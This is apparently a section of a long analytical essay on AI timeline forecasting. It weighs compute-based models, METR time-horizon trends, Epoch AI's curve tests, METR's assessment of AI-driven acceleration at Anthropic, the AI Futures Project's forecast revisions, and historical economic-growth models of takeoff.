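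The two retrospectives also disagree about *test-time compute*, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Alexander thinks its arrival in 2024 was too small a change to count as the new approach Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it changed the relation Cotra relied on. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A commenter there partly defends Cotra, arguing that test-time compute provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that developers can't keep scaling it up because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

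Nobody could have worked out the size of the change from the 2020 figures. Counting it as "algorithmic progress" afterwards keeps the formula intact but doesn't make the forecast any better. Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single fixed values for important inputs. A range for algorithmic progress would have made an early date look less surprising.

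### How well training compute predicts capability now

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. It expresses a model's capability $C$ as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the number of training operations, $k$ is the effect of compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate $k$, the researchers compared models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods. They then calculated $b$ for frontier models and measured how fast it rose.

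The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. These figures give the sixfold yearly saving in compute mentioned earlier, since $e^{0.297/0.168}$ is about 6. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods account for more than half of the rise.

GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Estimates put their training compute at about $2\times10^{25}$ and $5\times10^{25}$ operations. With $k = 0.168$, the extra compute explains a gain of $0.168 \times \ln 2.5 = 0.15$, or about 15% of the difference in scores. Reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute. Ranking models by compute can also put them in the wrong order, since GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5 but scored only 2.09.

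Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some of those models advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated their compute. A forecaster whose data contain such overestimates will underestimate algorithmic progress.

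Part of this improvement comes after pretraining. Like the OpenAI models compared earlier, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家.

"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

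That is much slower than sixfold, but the experiments used at most $10^{19}$ operations, fairly easy benchmarks and only publicly known methods. They also left out reinforcement learning. The gap suggests that a forecaster shouldn't apply one efficiency figure to every scale and task.

None of this clearly shows that $k$ itself has changed. Estimates from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, were 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Depending on the family, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times. The lower estimate for the last family might mean that extra compute now helps less, but twelve models aren't enough to tell, and the researchers found the result puzzling. The evidence that $b$ has risen is much stronger. For compute, the change has mainly been a shift in level, as in the apple grower's second field,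 and its effect on models built with the same methods may be much as before.

### The case that compute still matters

The size of one training run is a poor measure of how much compute went into a model. Developers also run experiments to find better methods, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on compute. After training, they need chips to run the models for customers and for their own research.

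Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes GPT-5's size partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Training a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4 would have occupied about half of them for three months. By another estimate, 44% of the company's compute went to running models for users, which left little for such a large training run alongside experiments. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were also cheaper ways to improve performance. On this account, developers paused scaling because they had too few chips and a better use for them, and they could resume when they had more.

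They may already have done so. thezvi describes the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 as a huge leap, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Better data or methods could explain some of the improvement, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

The best compute measure for forecasting AI timelines may be a developer's total supply, including what it uses for experiments and for running its own AI researchers. AI systems that do research strengthen the case for this measure, because each one needs chips to run on. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, and that he considers compute essential to that research.

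Compute grew so steadily from 2019 to 2025 that we can't yet tell from the record how much algorithmic progress depends on the supply of compute. If algorithmic progress depends heavily on experiments, a slowdown in chip supply would slow both parts of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. A forecast that slowed only one of them would put AGI too early.

### What to do with compute relations from before 2024

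The right treatment depends on what the old relation was supposed to predict.

| Old relation | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A given number of operations produces a given capability | Re-express as effective compute | Better methods have shifted the level |
| Ten times more compute improves a model by a given amount if the methods stay the same | Keep, but discount | The effect still exists, but estimates of it vary widely |
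| The largest training run produces the most capable model | Drop | GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute |

The compute needed to match an old model today is its training compute divided by $A^t$, where $A$ is the yearly gain in efficiency and $t$ is the model's age in years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, matching it in December 2026 would take about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. At Epoch AI's lower figure of 3 times a year, it would take about $3\times10^{23}$.

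The gap between those answers grows with the age of the model, which is a good reason to give older models less weight even after correcting them. Suppose the true value of $A$ could easily be twice or half the forecaster's estimate. The corrected compute could then be off by a factor of 2 after one year and a factor of 8 after three. With $k = 0.168$, those errors amount to 0.12 and 0.35 units of capability. Suppose also that models with the same effective compute typically differ by 0.2 units for other reasons, and that four old models share the error in $A$. The earlier formula for weighting regimes then gives a current model about 2.4 times the weight of each old model if the old models are one year old, and about 13 times if they are three years old.

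Fixed compute thresholds in law need the same correction. McCandlish argues that a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations can miss capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to $10^{25}$. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would soon need correcting too.

Using effective compute also risks circular reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers efficiency gains from capability scores. If a forecaster calculates effective compute from those gains, the result will fit the same scores well whether or not it can predict new ones. A fairer test is to fix $k$ and $A$ now, forecast new models' scores in real time, and compare the accuracy of those forecasts with that of a simple extension of the recent trend.

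## AI timelines from capability trends: how much of the record to use

A forecaster can extend the trend in what AI systems can do instead of counting inputs to research. Each past model release is a case, with its release date as the driver and its measured capability as the outcome. Capability has risen faster since about 2024, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give older models.

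### Measuring the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI capability in human terms. METR measures it in four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and use the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
2. Run the AI system on every task six times.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
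4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Forecasters also use a stricter 80% horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who set the times had no background in the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

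### What the choice of window does

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR later used its larger set of tasks to estimate a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, also well below seven months.

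The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours (3.4 doublings) or a working year of 2,000 hours (7.0 doublings).

| Doubling time | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 | 49 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 3 months | 10 | 21 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 12 | 21 |

The last row allows for a trend that keeps accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual argument for expecting this, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should need little more to work for several months. Acceleration makes little difference to the nearer target but brings the working-year target forward by seven months.

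The recent models are the most relevant cases, but there are few of them, and METR has had trouble measuring them. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that a 12-hour horizon was already close to the limit of METR's tasks, because longer ones are expensive to build and check. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster should treat such results as lower bounds, or at least give them a wide margin of error.

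With so few recent models, moving the break by one release can more than double the estimated speedup. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made with its own version of the ECI. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it comes at the next release, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times the old rate. The old rate hardly changes because it is estimated from many models. The later break leaves very few models to estimate the new rate, so the jump to Mythos Preview largely determines it.

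### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A better way to choose a trend is to see which one would have predicted later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, ran this test on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools

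The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, $t$ is time and the other letters are quantities to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others | A new kind of model has its own level and pace |
| Broken line | Straight line whose slope may change once | At most one change of pace |
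| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Capability becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the record, predicted the capabilities of later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. They had chosen in advance to compare errors over the next six months. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster, they also prepared the data in four ways, including one version with only record-setting models and another that filled in the days between releases. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

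Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for its unusual conditions. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so it might not reveal a break even if there was one.

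The split is by type of model rather than age, so a non-reasoning model released in 2025 belongs to the old regime. The boundary isn't exact, because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation per answer at about the same time.

The study is good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but much weaker evidence about the present growth rate. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, and leaving out one observation could change which curve predicted best. Curves with similar forecasts for the next six months can differ greatly after three years. Epoch AI also chose the eight curves after reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw the second line, and the split doesn't help predict when a third might be needed.

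A deeper objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI has no scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, people can't say that progress has sped up. If a score grows as $t^2$, for instance, its square root grows linearly, and nobody can say which of the two is capability itself.

This objection is strong against claims of gradual acceleration but weaker against claims of a sudden break. If a score's slope doubles on a particular day, it also doubles that day on any other smooth scale that keeps models in the same order, such as the score's square root. In practice, researchers average over a year or more on each side of a break, so the choice of scale still has some effect on their estimates. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by predicting when AI will pass a specific test instead of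 how fast "capability" will grow.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The trends so far come from public models, but developers have stronger models that they haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used some of these as cases. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, records of training compute, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

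METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the recent data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7 times.

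Chance alone is unlikely to explain the steeper line. On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.16, so the estimate is about four standard errors above no change. That exceeds even the threshold of about three that applies when the date of the break is chosen from the data. But the calculation treats the models as independent, although successive models from one company share methods, data and staff.

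METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits METR's guess, since the line steepens around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

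Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's access depends on company policy, which makes some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

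The test scores may overstate how much progress has sped up. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The earlier trend was about 15.5 points a year, so his estimate implies a gain of about 22 points in the following year. Forecasting another 29 points, the past year's gain, would assume that the jump recurs.

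thezvi accepts that a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace was a reasonable reading of the public models, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He is right about METR's reasons, but a reader who can't see the other evidence has to decide how far to trust the people who saw it.

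The comparison also depends on the older cases used as a baseline. Infobae reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate any later increase. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Anthropic later said in its filing for a stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, a judgment based partly on what it expected from its next models.

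A reasonable reader could therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress on easily tested tasks has sped up, but much less confident that the pace has doubled or that AI caused most of the speedup.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's later forecasts use several milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table gives median dates, meaning that the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to be reached before the date as after it.

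| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| Before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| After METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December model's dates are later than those in the original scenario. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence, and attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. In February 2026 the group reviewed its original scenario and judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

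Forecasters then moved their dates earlier in response to newer models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks and new models' continued fit with the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of only one year of work, down from three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

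A simple extrapolation shows the relative size of those two changes, although the group's model is more complicated. Growing from one hour to three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster rate reduces that to 50 months, and adding the lower requirement reduces it to 44. The choice of which part of the record to use therefore shortened the extrapolated time by about three times as much as the change in target.

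In August the group looked for an alternative to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and that people disagreed about whether the trend would speed up. The group preferred to extrapolate how much faster AI makes software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how long that gain takes to double. The new method changed the group's dates only slightly.

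METR's report on Anthropic had a much larger effect. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.7$ times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

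The February review found events moving a third slower than the scenario, and the November one put them five months ahead of it. The two are not directly comparable, because the February review covered many predictions and the November one covered only how much AI was speeding up research at one company. The November result is also sensitive to the objections to METR's estimate. With Ord's 1.4 and the same 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.3, well below 1.7.

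The group named METR's report as the largest single influence on its revision, though it considered other evidence too. thezvi agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Others, including Greenblatt, had been surprised in both directions. In 2025 he took seriously the possibility of an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that month. In 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and after METR's report he said that he had been seriously wrong.

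### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these measures use tasks that a computer can score, and developers can train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

METR's next set of tests included work that requires more judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

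Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

METR's human times explain part of the gap. A specialist who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR hired, so a task METR counts as several hours long may take that specialist well under an hour. Even divided by ten, the benchmark figures would still be three to four times too high.

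If the remaining gap stayed constant, it wouldn't affect the doubling time, but it would delay any milestone defined by real work. With a four-month doubling time, going from 16 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from nine hours, it takes 17 months.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If so, a forecaster would need a slower rate as well as a lower starting point. But a few months at one company provide even less data than the benchmark trend is based on. As models improve, staff may also give them harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even while the AI gets better.

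Short reliable tasks at OpenAI don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. An assistant that quickly completes many small tasks can speed up research without being able to work alone for a day. A high success rate isn't always necessary either. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that more spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their result is harder to reconcile with METR's 80%, and the published evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

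Tests that are easy to mark can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's improvement on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### How much weight the seven-month rate deserves

The earlier formula for the best share of old cases works for growth rates if the squared standard error of each rate replaces $s^2/n$:

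$$L = \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{new}} + v_{\text{old}} + d^2}$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the squared standard errors, and $d$ is how much the forecaster thinks the true rate has changed. Doubling every seven months is 1.71 doublings a year, and doubling every four months is 3. The old rate should come only from models released before the suspected break, so that no model counts toward both rates.

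The table uses an assumed standard error of 0.1 doublings a year for the old rate. It shows the best weight to give that rate, and how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 to 167 hours at the combined rate.

| Standard error of the new rate | Assumed change $d$ | Share for the old rate | Combined doubling time | Months to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 9% | 4.2 months | 14 |
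| 0.8 | 1.3 | 27% | 4.5 months | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 38% | 4.8 months | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% | 5.8 months | 19 |

In the first two rows, the whole difference between the rates is assumed to be real. A forecaster who accepts Epoch AI's evidence of a break, and considers the arrival of reasoning models a reasonable explanation for it, should use weights closer to these rows than to the last two. The seven-month rate then has a share of perhaps 10–25%. Saturated tasks increase the error in the new rate, which raises the old rate's share.

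The case for discarding the earlier rate is weaker for Anthropic's later acceleration, because the new period is only a year long and some of its gain may be a one-off. The models from 2024 and 2025 therefore deserve more weight in this comparison than the models from before 2024 do in the first.

Models that barely affect the estimated rate of progress are still useful for estimating how far a single release typically lands above or below the trend. A forecaster who has only a few recent models and ignores this scatter could mistake one unusually good release for the start of a new trend.

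The formula assumes that the recent rate will continue, which nobody can confirm from the past record. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could expand it quickly for a while, and the trend may slow when they no longer can. AI that speeds up research could instead make the trend faster. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a return to seven-month doublings should report a 70% chance of reaching the working month in about 14 months and a 30% chance that it takes about 24, with a margin of error around each, rather than average the rates to get a single date about 15 months away.

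## Takeoff speeds from the history of economic growth

METR's record of time horizons begins in 2019, but some forecasters of takeoff speed use a record of economic growth that begins before modern humans existed. World output has grown faster since people took up farming, and faster again since the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings a third acceleration, the first two may show how large it will be.

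*Gross world product* (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. AI Impacts describes a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if GWP completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Forecasters disagree about which part of the growth record to use. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether they should follow the very long trend of acceleration or the recent trend of stagnation.

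### Two transitions and a doubling time of weeks

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) divides history into *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at a steady pace. Hanson fitted these modes to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the older estimates use population as a proxy for output, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

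| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would be faster than the current one by a ratio similar to those of the two earlier transitions, 246 and 144. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by these ratios gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He thought the change could come within a century.

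The two results agree closely, but two cases are very weak evidence about a third. If such ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the next one runs from about 0.5 to 68,000, which includes a slowdown. The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson's sum of four modes fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It adds a mode between farming and industry, and its ratios imply a next doubling time between 18 days and 4 years.

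Even the 6.3-year doubling time is partly a projection. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he believed the economy was halfway through a slow transition to the faster rate. Output then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Applying the same ratios to 19 years gives a doubling time of four to seven weeks.

### More people, more ideas

Hanson's modes describe the acceleration without giving it a cause. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed one. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so a larger population has more inventors and everyone can benefit from each invention. His simplest model has three steps:

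1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.
2. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until income is back at subsistence. The population therefore grows at a rate proportional to the improvement in technology.
3. Combining the two, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

If $p$ is the population and $c$ is a constant, then

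$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t) = \frac{1}{c\,(T-t)}$$

In this model the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, whereas under exponential growth it stays constant. The population becomes infinite at the date $T$. Kremer estimated $c$ at about 0.52% a year for each billion people. Starting from one billion, the first doubling takes 95 years, the second 48 and the third 24, and the population becomes infinite after 191 years.

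The next table compares the formula with Kremer's data. Each actual rate is the average up to the next date in his series.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth from the formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1930 | 1,987 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

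In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to gross world product (GWP) since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. The growth rate in the model is proportional to $y^B$, where $y$ is GWP, and he estimated $B$ at about 0.55. Any $B$ above zero makes output infinite in a finite time. The median date for this was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman regarded infinite output as impossible and took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable.

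His model fits the last three centuries badly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 5% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820, and it also underestimated growth up to 1870 and 1913. It has overestimated growth since 1990. A curve with an exponent of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been rising by more than 6% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged less than 4%. Keeping the exponent but starting from the actual growth rate moves the date of infinite output to about 2069.

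### How the feedback broke

Kremer's second step stopped working when people became rich enough to want fewer children. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that fertility in developed countries has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen. More output now makes people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Bradshaw (2026) places the breakdown in the 1950s for the world as a whole. The later date makes sense because fertility fell later in poorer countries.

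This break is easier to accept than most of those discussed earlier, because birth records show the change in mechanism without reference to economic growth. A forecast made in 1960 has also failed. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the population curve and, apparently in jest, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. The population on that day was about 8 billion. Kremer's coefficient implies growth of more than 4% a year for a population of that size, but the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

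The acceleration in output ended too. According to Davidson, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that rate, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. Instead, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

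The most plausible explanation for the steady rate is that new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $R$ the number of researchers, $g$ their productivity and $\beta$ the strength of this effect:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{g\,R}{A^{\beta}}$$

Technology's growth rate stays constant only if $R$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so technology then grows at $1/\beta$ times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. When population growth slows, growth in the number of researchers eventually slows too, and so does technological growth.

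A forecaster who gives most weight to recent decades will expect steady growth at best. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity has risen by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.67% after fifty years.

### AI workers as a growing population

Davidson argues that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, which held when food limited the population. If machines could do any job for less than a person costs, extra output could fund more AI workers. Those workers would produce more ideas, which would raise output further. He calls growth of over 30% a year *explosive*.

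Roodman gives a simple example of how such a loop accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, raising each input from 2 to 6 and output to $6 \times 6 = 36$. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

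If Davidson is right, an economy with such AI would be more like the centuries before 1880 than the century after, and a forecaster should weight cases by regime instead of recency. He says his claim means that growth will work as it did for most of history, though it can sound like "this time is different".

The older regime is much better evidence for the direction of this forecast than for its speed. If the feedback returned today with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, starting from the growth rate of 2000–2019, output would rise by 50% in the first decade, compared with 44% if growth stayed constant. Growth would take more than 40 years to reach 30% a year. For growth to become explosive soon after AI arrives, AI workers would have to multiply much faster than people did. That is plausible, because factories can make chips faster than parents can raise children, but we can't learn how much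 faster from old population records.

### The quality of the ancient data

The case for the older regime also depends on whether growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might suppose. He thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a single change of phase rather than one stage of a continuous acceleration.

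An error in one ancient population figure can reverse the trend. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth was 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% from then to 1500. If there were really 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than Kremer's figure, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration turns into a slowdown. Kremer's and Hanson's studies also don't confirm each other, because both rely largely on the same history of world population, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

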